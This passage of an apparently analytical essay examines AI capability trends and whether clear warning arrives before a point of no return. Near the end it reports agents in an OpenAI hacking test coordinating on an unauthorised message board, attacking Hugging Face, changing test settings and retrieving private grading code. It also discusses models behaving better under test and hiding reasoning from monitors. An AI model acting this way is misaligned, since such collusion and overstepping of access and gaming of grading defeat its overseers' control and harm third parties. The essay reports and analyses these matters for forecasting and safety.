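If the errors in copies' forecasts have a correlation of 0.8, averaging a hundred copies reduces the variance by only a fifth. Adding weaker forecasters can make a team less accurate. In the Metaculus comparison, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, while a team of the best ten trailed by 0.26. Copying is most useful for work that divides into separate pieces, such as holding conversations or searching software for flaws.

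Small advantages in several fields can combine into a large one. If a project has ten steps that must all succeed, and skilled people manage each with a probability of 0.9, they complete the project 35% of the time. An AI that manages each step with a probability of 0.98 is close to the ceiling and only slightly ahead of people on each step, but it completes the project 82% of the time.

Now suppose luck limits the chance of success at one step to 50% for everyone. The AI's overall success rate falls to 42% and the people's to 19%, so the AI keeps its relative advantage, although no single attempt can have more than a 50% chance of success. Five independent attempts would give the AI a 93% chance of succeeding at least once. Defenders can prevent that by noticing the first failure and stopping further attempts. A low ceiling in one field therefore protects people only if the AI's plan depends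 on that field and defenders can limit how often the AI tries.

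## Reading task-horizon trends for signs of a plateau

An AI that does slightly better than people at each step can do much better at a long project, so progress on long tasks is especially relevant to safety. The best-known measure of this progress is METR's time horizon, which has grown roughly exponentially since 2019. Someone waiting for evidence about how capable AI can become needs to know how soon a slowdown would show up in this trend, and whether anything else could be mistaken for a slowdown.

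### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score.
2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
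3. It runs each AI model about six times on every task and has people review any run in which the model may have cheated the scoring.
4. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.
5. It plots these horizons against the models' release dates. On a logarithmic scale exponential growth is a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

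If a task takes people a time *t* and the model's horizon is *h*, the curve in step 4 gives the chance of success as

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model that solves 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks has a *β* of 2 and a horizon of two hours.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works on them, since AI typically completes tasks several times faster than people do. It also doesn't show how much success varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

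The method becomes unreliable when models can do nearly every task in the test. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 would take people at least eight hours. It had timed people on only five of those 31. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 then scored a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because a model that rarely fails provides little data for estimating the task length at which it succeeds half the time. By May, METR was warning that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. If METR had kept the same tasks, its chart would soon have stopped showing progress, however much the models improved.

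On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published results on longer and more open-ended tasks. Task horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

Results are weaker on work that needs judgment. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor was not surprised by this and welcomed the more creative tests. But none of the models' evaluation designs was useful, and a score of zero can't reveal a trend, because it would stay at zero until a model produced a useful design, even if models were steadily getting better at designing evaluations.

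### Why early data can't reveal a ceiling

Forecasters often represent growth towards a ceiling with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve also called a sigmoid. If *C* is the ceiling, *k* the initial growth rate and *d*₀ the date of the turning point, the horizon on date *d* is

*h* = *C* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*d* − *d*₀)))

Long before the turning point, this is almost the same as the exponential *C*e^(*k*(*d* − *d*₀)). Dividing the logistic by that exponential gives

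1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*d* − *d*₀))) = 1 − *h*/*C*

The logistic therefore falls below the exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling already reached. The gap is 10% when the horizon is a tenth of the ceiling, and 50% at the turning point, where the horizon is half the ceiling.

METR's measurements are much less precise than that. Its January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. An error that large makes a 10% gap undetectable, and even a 50% gap would be hard to detect in a single model.

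The doubling time is a better indicator because it is estimated from many models. The table shows how it changes along a logistic curve, starting from 3.6 months.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Doubling time at that moment | Average doubling time over the past year | Distance from the turning point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 24 months before |
| 10% | 4.0 months | 3.8 months | 11 months before |
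| 25% | 4.8 months | 4.0 months | 6 months before |
| 50% | 7.2 months | 4.9 months | At the turning point |
| 75% | 14.4 months | 7.0 months | 6 months after |
| 90% | 36 months | 12.9 months | 11 months after |

On the logistic curve, the horizon takes about 11 months to go from a tenth of the ceiling to half of it, and for most of that time the measured trend barely changes. The doubling time averaged over the past year lengthens by a fifth only about three months before the horizon reaches half the ceiling. When METR changed its task suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell by about as much, from 165 days to 131. Until those last three months, a real slowdown would therefore change the measured doubling time less than the new task suite did.

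The same problem makes any estimate of the ceiling unstable. Suppose the horizon is 27 hours and seems to be 10% below the exponential, which implies a ceiling of 270 hours. If the estimated gap could be off by 30 percentage points, the true gap might be 40%, which implies a ceiling of about 68 hours, or zero, which implies no ceiling. METR gives this as one reason for not fitting logistic curves to its data, since small early differences can produce "wildly different asymptotes" (ceilings).

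AI progress may not follow a logistic curve. In Hex, playing strength rose along a nearly straight line until it reached perfect play. A trend like that would give even less warning of a plateau than a logistic curve.

### The sigmoid forecast of February 2026

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) tried to find the turning point anyway in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 models, each among the best of its time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's turning point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. METR had argued that any such point was far in the future.

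Their curve fitted the data much better than METR's exponential did, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But they acknowledged that the comparison was unfair, because they had minimised errors in the horizon itself while METR had minimised errors in its logarithm. With their method, a 10% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173-minute horizon counts about ten times as much as predicting a horizon of zero for GPT-4, whose horizon was about five minutes. The last few models therefore determine most of the curve's shape, and their horizons are the least certain.

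Ge and colleagues also offered an explanation for a plateau. In their second model, an AI's horizon depends on the product of two abilities, one from the base model and one from training it to reason step by step, and each follows its own sigmoid. They estimated that the turning point was November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. They proved that a product of evenly spaced sigmoids keeps growing quickly until the last one passes its turning point, and then levels off. A long exponential trend could thus come from a series of separate technologies, each taking over as the previous one stops improving, in which case it would continue only if researchers found another.

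The authors had too little data to test their curves on later models. They called continued exponential growth plausible and said they aimed to show how fragile the existing forecasts were.

They didn't state the ceiling, but it is easy to estimate because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the turning point. On the scale they used, METR had measured o3, released in April 2025, at 94 minutes, and Grok 4, released that July, at 109. Interpolating to the turning point on 6 June gives about 103 minutes, so the ceiling was about 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours.

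The preprint is dated 9 February. METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 289 minutes in December 2025, 40% above that ceiling, although the interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes and so didn't rule the ceiling out. Eleven days after the preprint's date, METR added an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

Part of that jump came from METR's new task suite, which raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55% and o3's by 29%. Raising the ceiling by the same 55% would put it at about 5.3 hours, at the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval. By November, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, which no reasonable adjustment could reconcile with the forecast.

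The explanation held up better than the curve because a product of sigmoids can fit any amount of progress if researchers keep adding new sigmoids. That flexibility also makes the explanation nearly impossible to refute. It is still useful for thinking about a plateau, since it directs attention to whether gains from current methods are running out and whether anything is ready to replace those methods.

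Forecasters who expected fast progress also had trouble interpreting the chart. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. By March, the measurement for Opus 4.6 had convinced her that her forecast was much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, though it comes from different tasks.

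### How long a trend should last

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander uses the failed forecast as his main example of predicting a plateau too early. His other examples are official forecasters who kept expecting solar installations to level off, and United Nations projections that birth rates would soon stop falling so fast. He argues that exponential trends must all end, but rarely do so when someone happens to be analysing them.

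Alexander thinks the best way to predict the end is to understand the process behind the trend. For people who don't, he suggests a rule known as Lindy's Law. If a trend has kept its shape for *T* years, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it lasts at least another *s* years is

*T* / (*T* + *s*)

which makes the median remaining time equal to *T*. Alexander counts from 2019, so the trend in AI should last about another seven years, with a 22% chance that it lasts less than two.

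But the rule counts from the last time the trend changed shape, which was probably later than 2019. Progress on several measures sped up when reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Counting from then gives a *T* of about 2.2 years by December 2026, and a 48% chance of another change within two years. If AI's help with research changed the trend again in late 2025, *T* is only about a year and the chance is about two in three. The rule gives no way to choose between these dates. It covers any change of shape, including another acceleration, so none of these figures is the chance of a plateau.

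A track record for the rule wouldn't help much either. Someone who looks at a trend at a random moment is equally likely to be in the first or second half of its life, so the rule's estimate will be too short half the time and too long the other half. Because this is true of any trend, the rule contains no information about AI, though it is a good defence against assuming that the end must be near.

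### Whether the scale is even

METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and elsewhere it rose at close to the rate METR assumes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

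To check their estimates, they fitted their model to some families of tasks and predicted the results on others. Their model did better than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures of accuracy, mostly because of the GPT-4-era models whose horizons fall in the flat region. They also found that repeated attempts at a task provide less information than they seem to. If attempts were independent, an AI model would have succeeded every time or failed every time on about 60% of tasks, but the figure was 83%.

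Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, but they warn that the scale relating human time to difficulty could become flat or steep again for tasks longer than about 30 hours. Suppose each doubling of human time beyond 30 hours adds twice as much difficulty as before. A model whose ability kept rising at the same rate would then double its horizon every 7.2 months instead of every 3.6, the same slowdown a logistic curve shows at its turning point. Someone looking only at the horizons couldn't tell whether the scale had changed or growth was logistic.

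One remedy is to track ability directly. Nguyen and Fithian estimate a score for each model from all its successes and failures, without converting it into hours. So far this score, suitably rescaled, follows METR's horizons almost perfectly. If the horizons flattened while the ability score kept rising, the tasks would be the more likely cause of the flattening.

The human times are another source of error. METR treats the average time of the people who succeeded as exact, although it often comes from only a few attempts and leaves out everyone who failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with this uncertainty included:

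- Counting failed human attempts raises the models' horizons by 28–47%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.
- The doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version.

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, so the 27-hour horizon is much less certain than the 3.6-month doubling time. But a bias that grows with task difficulty would change the doubling time too. If METR's best people tended to attempt its hardest tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the measured one. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

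Hours are also an odd unit for ability. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours. If ability were proportional to the horizon, that single release would have added more ability than all earlier AI research combined, which is hard to believe. The time people need for a task may instead grow exponentially with its difficulty, in which case an exponential rise in horizons reflects steady gains in ability. Nobody has found a scale on which equal steps clearly mean equal improvements, and that includes exam-style scores and Elo ratings.

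Stretching or squeezing the scale can make steady progress look faster or slower, but it can't make a model that solves new tasks look like one that doesn't. Evidence that improvement has stopped is therefore more trustworthy than evidence that it has slowed, though it comes later.

### Other measures of progress

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a better test than Ge and colleagues could. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each data set, checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated this. The four data sets covered METR's horizons, an index of mathematics tests, a machine-learning test called WeirdML, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

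Progress had sped up on all of them except WeirdML. Two straight lines usually fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. (For METR's horizons, the lines are fitted to the logarithm of the horizon, so a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.) WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't concentrated on. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to show a change.

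Epoch AI designed this test to find acceleration. Most of its eight curves could only be straight or bend upwards, so it gives little evidence about whether a plateau was starting. The three measures that sped up also overlap heavily. They mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well, and many of the harder tests date from the same period as the reasoning models. If reinforcement learning stopped producing gains, all three would probably flatten together.

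Pretraining loss depends much less on the choice of tasks than task horizons do. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. If loss kept falling while horizons flattened, that would suggest that base models were still improving and that the problem was in later training or in the tests. But nobody knows how much a given drop in loss adds to practical ability.

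Evidence from inside AI companies is mixed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The benchmark horizons are estimates converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Some gap is unsurprising, because METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result.

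A constant gap between benchmark and real-work horizons would mean only that real work is harder. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. If this slower growth continued for a year or two, it would be the best available evidence of a plateau in practical usefulness. But so far it covers only four months at one company, and it could easily reflect a change in the work employees gave the models.

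METR's study of Anthropic points the other way. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the company's recent acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI is speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7. Their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, reached that level five months later. They now expect that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI. That forecast relies heavily on one estimate, and METR cautions that much of the redacted evidence for that estimate had several plausible interpretations.

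If AI keeps speeding up its own development, a ceiling would become harder to see in advance. If the growth rate doubled, the task horizon would rise from a tenth of the ceiling to half of it in less than six months instead of 11. The acceleration could also cancel out the early part of the slowdown, keeping the doubling time constant while the horizon approached the ceiling.

### What a real plateau would look like

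A flat line on METR's chart would by itself be weak evidence of a low ceiling. In the worked example, a plateau had to be about 3.9 times as likely under a low ceiling as under a high one to justify cancelling a commitment. METR's old tasks nearly produced a flat line in the spring of 2026, while the models were still improving quickly, so a flat line is also quite likely if the ceiling is high. The other measures help identify why the line is flat.

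| What people observe | Likeliest explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Horizons flatten, and the best models solve nearly every task | The test has run out of hard tasks |
| Horizons flatten, but ability scores keep rising | Longer tasks are harder than their human times suggest |
| Checkable tasks improve, but judgment and real work stall | Reinforcement learning isn't carrying over to work that is hard to score |
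| Horizons flatten, but pretraining loss keeps falling quickly | Training after the first stage has reached a limit |
| Everything slows soon after spending on computation slows | Money or hardware is the constraint |
| Everything slows while spending and research effort keep growing | Current methods are running out |

Only the last pattern would be substantial evidence about the ceiling, and only if it met three further conditions. First, the average doubling time over a year should have roughly doubled, to about seven months, because a new set of tasks can cause smaller changes. On the logistic curve, this happens about six months after the turning point, at three quarters of the ceiling. Second, the slowdown should appear at several companies, since a single developer could slow down because of a bad decision. Third, the tests must still contain many tasks that people can do and models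 can't, a requirement that gets more expensive to meet as the tasks get longer.

A plateau would also have to last to suggest a real limit. According to Ge and colleagues, progress in base models began to slow just after the first reasoning model came out, so the new method was already available when the old one weakened. A plateau of a few months would fit a similar switch between methods. A plateau of several years, while well-funded researchers tried many different approaches, would be much harder to explain without a real limit.

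By December 2026 the only hints of a plateau were the weak results on judgment and the slower growth inside OpenAI, which match the third row of the table. Horizons were growing faster than they had a few years earlier, which rules out a plateau in the recent past. But a ceiling of 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, would still have had almost no visible effect on the data.

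## Whether clear evidence arrives before the point of no return

A plateau would be evidence that AI capability has a low ceiling, and people would mostly lose money if that evidence came late. Evidence of a high ceiling is more urgent, because people have to receive it, agree on a response and finish building the response while they can still change the outcome. Writers on AI risk have argued for years about whether there will be enough time, and three cases from 2026 test their arguments.

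### A deadline that may pass unnoticed

People often picture an AI takeover as the day when machines hold political power. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover*, argues that planners should care about an earlier date, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk. He gives three examples of how that could happen before any machine ruled anything:

- A developer has a superhuman AI safely contained, but nobody knows how to give it acceptable goals, and competitors will release their own versions before anyone can talk them out of it.
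- Weaker AI systems have become so profitable that there is too much political opposition to slowing down, while safety research falls further behind.
- AI tools for persuasion have made politics so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously.

The AI in the last two examples isn't very capable, so a measure's danger level may be well below the point at which AI could defeat people directly. Kokotajlo also doubts that the loss of influence will happen on a single day. It could take years, and it may already have begun.

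Faster economic growth might come too late to serve as a warning, even though governments already measure growth and it is hard to dismiss as hype. Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, points out that faster growth and the point of no return could result from different AI abilities, each after its own delay. Anyone who expects the two to coincide has to explain why both the abilities and the delays should match.

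He gives several reasons why growth might come later. To speed up the world economy, companies have to design products, build factories and displace established firms, which takes years even with excellent AI. The AI also has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces. A system that costs a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive for that, but a political faction might still find it worth the money. And at first, a hostile AI might only need to convince the authorities that its safety training had worked, without having to conquer anyone. Many respected people would probably be saying the training had worked already.

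Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. World economic growth didn't clearly speed up until about 1850, so if the people they ruled had relied on it as a warning, it would have come 150 years late.

One analogy can't show how often conquest comes before growth, and Kokotajlo warns against relying on it. He accepts that the point of no return might come when economic growth speeds up, or years afterwards, though in a later review of his post he still thought it would probably come before the speed-up. His argument is a good reason not to use growth as the warning sign, but tests of AI's abilities can detect a change long before it shows up in the economy.

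### Smoke without a fire alarm

In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, students filled in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% reacted, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Among eight groups of three real students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) uses this experiment to explain what fire alarms are for. Smoke under a door is stronger evidence of fire than a ringing bell, since most alarms are false. But when the bell rings, everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky predicts that there will be signs of approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), but that they will always be open to dispute and nothing will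 serve as a shared alarm.

Part of his argument is historical. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. Both men were leaders in their fields. Most people know much less than those on the leading project, so their inability to see how to build something is weak evidence about how close it is.

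He also doubts that confident forecasts about AI come from any real model of progress. At a conference where prominent researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive feat they were sure AI couldn't achieve within two years. After a silence, two answered tentatively. One predicted that AI wouldn't reach 80% on Winograd schemas, a test of common sense on which it then scored 50–60%. Within months, AI unexpectedly reached about 70%.

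Even a clear success can leave people unsure what it means. The first impressive tasks AI manages are likely to be those whose difficulty people overestimated, so a sceptic can reasonably reply that the task was easier than it looked. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, people learned more about how hard chess is for computers than about how close AGI was.

Some scientists had named signs that would convince them, such as an AI that seemed smart in conversation. Yudkowsky objected in an essay that by then the AI might already be an AGI. A later commenter thought ChatGPT met this standard and asked whether it was therefore an AGI. People could evidently see the sign and still disagree about what it meant.

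MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted Yudkowsky's conclusion that people who don't act despite the ambiguity will "not act at all until after it's essentially over, in the average case". His evidence is selective. Wright's and Fermi's forecasts are famous partly because they were so wrong. Yudkowsky acknowledges that people have also said "fifty years" when it was true, but he doesn't count those cases. His examples are a reason to distrust confident forecasts of a long wait, but they don't show that the wait will be short.

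Grace disputed the fire alarm metaphor in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021), arguing that groups often respond to ambiguous dangers without one decisive signal. The fear of looking foolish comes in degrees, and people can reduce it by speaking first or making their concern public. The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier*, for example, makes it easier for a colleague to voice the same worry. Embarrassment no longer seems to be the main obstacle in AI. Competition between companies and countries better explains why people who openly call for a slowdown keep building.

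### The case for a long warning

Gradualists expect weaker forms of any dangerous ability to appear first, in products that many people use. They often discuss this as the speed of "takeoff", the period in which AI becomes powerful enough to transform the world. According to Kokotajlo, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today, so governments would almost certainly notice.

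Gradual progress should also bring warning shots, which are smaller failures that people can learn from before a catastrophic one. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* distinguishes warning shots from fire alarms, which signal that AI has become highly capable and usually involve no damage or misbehaviour.

But a slow takeoff can still be quick by political standards. Christiano once described it as like the Industrial Revolution, "but 10x-100x faster". That revolution is usually dated from 1760, and world growth clearly rose around 1850, about 90 years later. The same change would take nine years at ten times the speed, which is enough for most safety measures, but only 11 months at a hundred times the speed, which is too short for nearly all of them.

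Kokotajlo's position is closer to gradualism than it first appears. In one of his scenarios, there are plenty of warning shots and everybody is alarmed, but the point of no return still comes before growth speeds up. Even if he and Christiano are both right that people will see signs, it would still be unclear how much time those signs leave before the point of no return.

Warning shots may also stop when people most need them. A weak system that misbehaves may be clumsy enough to get caught, but a system that could outmanoeuvre its developers would have strong reason to avoid small, visible failures. If several warning shots are followed by a quiet period, developers may have fixed the problem, or the systems may have become better at hiding it.

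### How long the warning has to last

The warning interval is the time between the moment when evidence of the danger becomes clear and the point of no return. Waiting for clear evidence works only if

warning interval > time to agree + lead time

Nobody knows how long the interval will be, but an illustration shows how demanding this condition is. Suppose that the interval is exponentially distributed with a mean of *w* months, so that once the evidence is clear, every month carries the same risk of being the last in which people can act. If agreeing and building take *t* months in total, the chance of finishing in time is

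*q* = e^(−*t*/*w*)

If the average warning is 24 months, and agreeing on a response takes 6 months and building it takes 18, *q* is e^(−1), or 0.37. The average warning is as long as the response takes, but most warnings are shorter than that because a few very long ones raise the average.

In the worked example, where a government can commit at a cost of 10 or risk losing 100, waiting is better only if the chance of timely evidence is above 0.74. At 0.37, waiting has an expected cost of about 20, twice that of committing now. To reach 0.74, the government would have to agree and build in about 7 months, since −24 × ln 0.74 is 7.2. If agreement still took six months, about one month would be left for building. With a 24-month response, the average warning would have to be about 80 months to reach the same chance.

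The exponential distribution is somewhat pessimistic because it makes very short warnings common. If the world instead has to pass through four separate stages before the point of no return, each with an exponentially distributed length averaging six months, the average warning is still 24 months, but the chance of finishing a 24-month response in time rises to 0.43. The chance reaches 0.74 if the government can respond in about 15 months, which is twice as long as the exponential distribution allows but still too short for most measures that need international agreement.

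Both versions assume that clear evidence always comes before the point of no return. If it comes first only with probability *s*, the chance of finishing in time is at most *s*, however fast the response. In this example, a government that puts *s* below 0.74 should therefore commit now, even if it could build everything overnight. Yudkowsky's argument implies a low *s*, while the gradualist case implies a high *s* and a long average warning. If Kokotajlo is right, the average warning is shorter than economic forecasts suggest, because the point of no return comes earlier.

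### What shortens the warning

If AI improves twice as fast, the time between the first clear sign and the point of no return is halved. AI may also speed up construction, but it probably won't make governments trust each other sooner.

Secrecy has a similar effect because it delays the start of the warning. A developer's best models may work inside the company for months before the public can use them. When outsiders do examine these models, the company may remove the most informative parts of the outsiders' published reports.

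Models can also delay clear evidence. A model that recognises a test and behaves better during it than in real use will look safer than it is, so the evidence may become clear only after people depend on the model. Developers also look for problems in the reasoning that models write out before they answer. If models do more of their thinking without writing it down, developers lose a chance to notice a harmful plan before a model acts on it. Both problems reduce *s* and shorten the warning.

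The table applies the exponential formula to some of these changes.

| Situation | Average warning | Time to agree and build | Chance of finishing in time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original example | 24 months | 24 months | 0.37 |
| Governments agree at once | 24 months | 18 months | 0.47 |
| They learn of the evidence four months late | 24 months | 28 months, including the delay | 0.31 |
| AI progress doubles in speed | 12 months | 24 months | 0.14 |
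| AI progress and construction both double in speed | 12 months | 15 months | 0.29 |
| The measure takes five years to build | 24 months | 66 months | 0.06 |

The last row matches the estimated lead time for data-centre verification. Even if everyone recognised the danger an average of two years in advance, a government that waited until then to start would almost certainly finish too late.

### ARC-AGI-3

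ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI can work out unfamiliar interactive puzzles without being told the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in March 2026, people could solve all of its puzzles and leading models scored under 1% (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79%.

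This is about as clear as evidence of capability gets. ARC Prize checked and published Astra's results, there was a human baseline, and outsiders could follow what happened without access to a company's secrets. People can still dispute what the results show. Astra scored 100% when ARC Prize ran it on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, so whether AI has solved the test depends on how much help a model may have. And as with Deep Blue, a sceptic can say that a test beaten in eight months must have been easier than its designers believed.

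The score had little practical effect beyond making the test less useful for comparing future models. No government or AI company appears to have tied a safety measure to it, so no one was required to act when it rose. Eight months would also have been a short warning. A government that started a 24-month response when the test came out, when models still scored near zero, would have been a third of the way through when Astra scored 70%.

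### Acceleration at Anthropic

The evidence that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was much less clear. In November 2025 the company reported that heavy users of its AI estimated their own speed-up at a median of 2 times. In the forum thread *wunan's Shortform*, one participant suspected that the figure was too high but noted that, if true, progress was ahead of even the most aggressive scenarios. Another didn't believe it, reasonably citing METR's finding that people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds up their work. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration.

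In August Anthropic reported publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report was less certain. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

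METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. If so, the public found out nearly four months late. A delay that long would use up more than half of the time available in the earlier illustration, where a government had only about seven months to agree and build.

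Much of the delay is due to unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, when Mythos was released, and that its rate hadn't lastingly changed. That argument was much harder to defend once the internal models were included. Outsiders therefore needed data on models they couldn't use in order to recognise a trend that was already under way.

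The size of the acceleration is still open to dispute. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores puts progress since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. With every developer's models included, the figure is 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. METR also relied on evidence that readers can't check. Anthropic said it had redacted information that might help other developers go faster, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to verify. Brinsa quotes METR admitting that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

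Some outsiders tried to check whether the main estimate was consistent with what staff were saying. In October staff told METR in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra shows that a speed-up this large can be compatible with only a doubling of overall progress. Capability comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms, so to double overall progress researchers would have to improve algorithms roughly 2–3 times as fast. If experiments and labour matter about equally in finding those improvements, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of that, or 4–9 times. Cotra then allows for each new improvement being harder to find and arrives at about 10 times. The agreement is encouraging, but the calculation uses a very simple model, and METR treats the polls as very loose evidence.

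Forecasters changed their minds quickly. Lifland and colleagues now infer from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. In August, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup at least that large by then. They now put the chance that AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%, and they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Mowshowitz was surprised only that so many others were surprised, since the companies had been saying much the same thing for months. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, expects full automation of AI research sooner than before but thinks that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress after that.

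The report had less effect on what companies do. At the start of November, Anthropic had said only that it might soon meet its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than observations of current ones. But neither Anthropic nor its competitors announced a halt to training.

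### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their hacking ability. METR published a brief independent investigation in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. According to OpenAI, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's research computers, changed the test's settings and retrieved private grading code.

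This was a warning shot in Kokotajlo's sense, and OpenAI itself used the phrase. It showed that large numbers of agents could coordinate in ways their developer had not intended, while people could still stop them and study what they had done. Outsiders also learned of it faster than they learned of the evidence from Anthropic, and a detailed investigation followed about a month later.

People have disagreed more about what the incident means than about whether it happened. California's AI safety law didn't require the incident to be reported, but the state sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). If the state is right, earlier evidence should already have been enough to prompt better safeguards.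 In Europe, some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts this kind of testing outside the AI Act, as The Next Web reports in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). But the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, according to a Reuters report (2026) citing Bloomberg.

### Convincing experts and moving institutions

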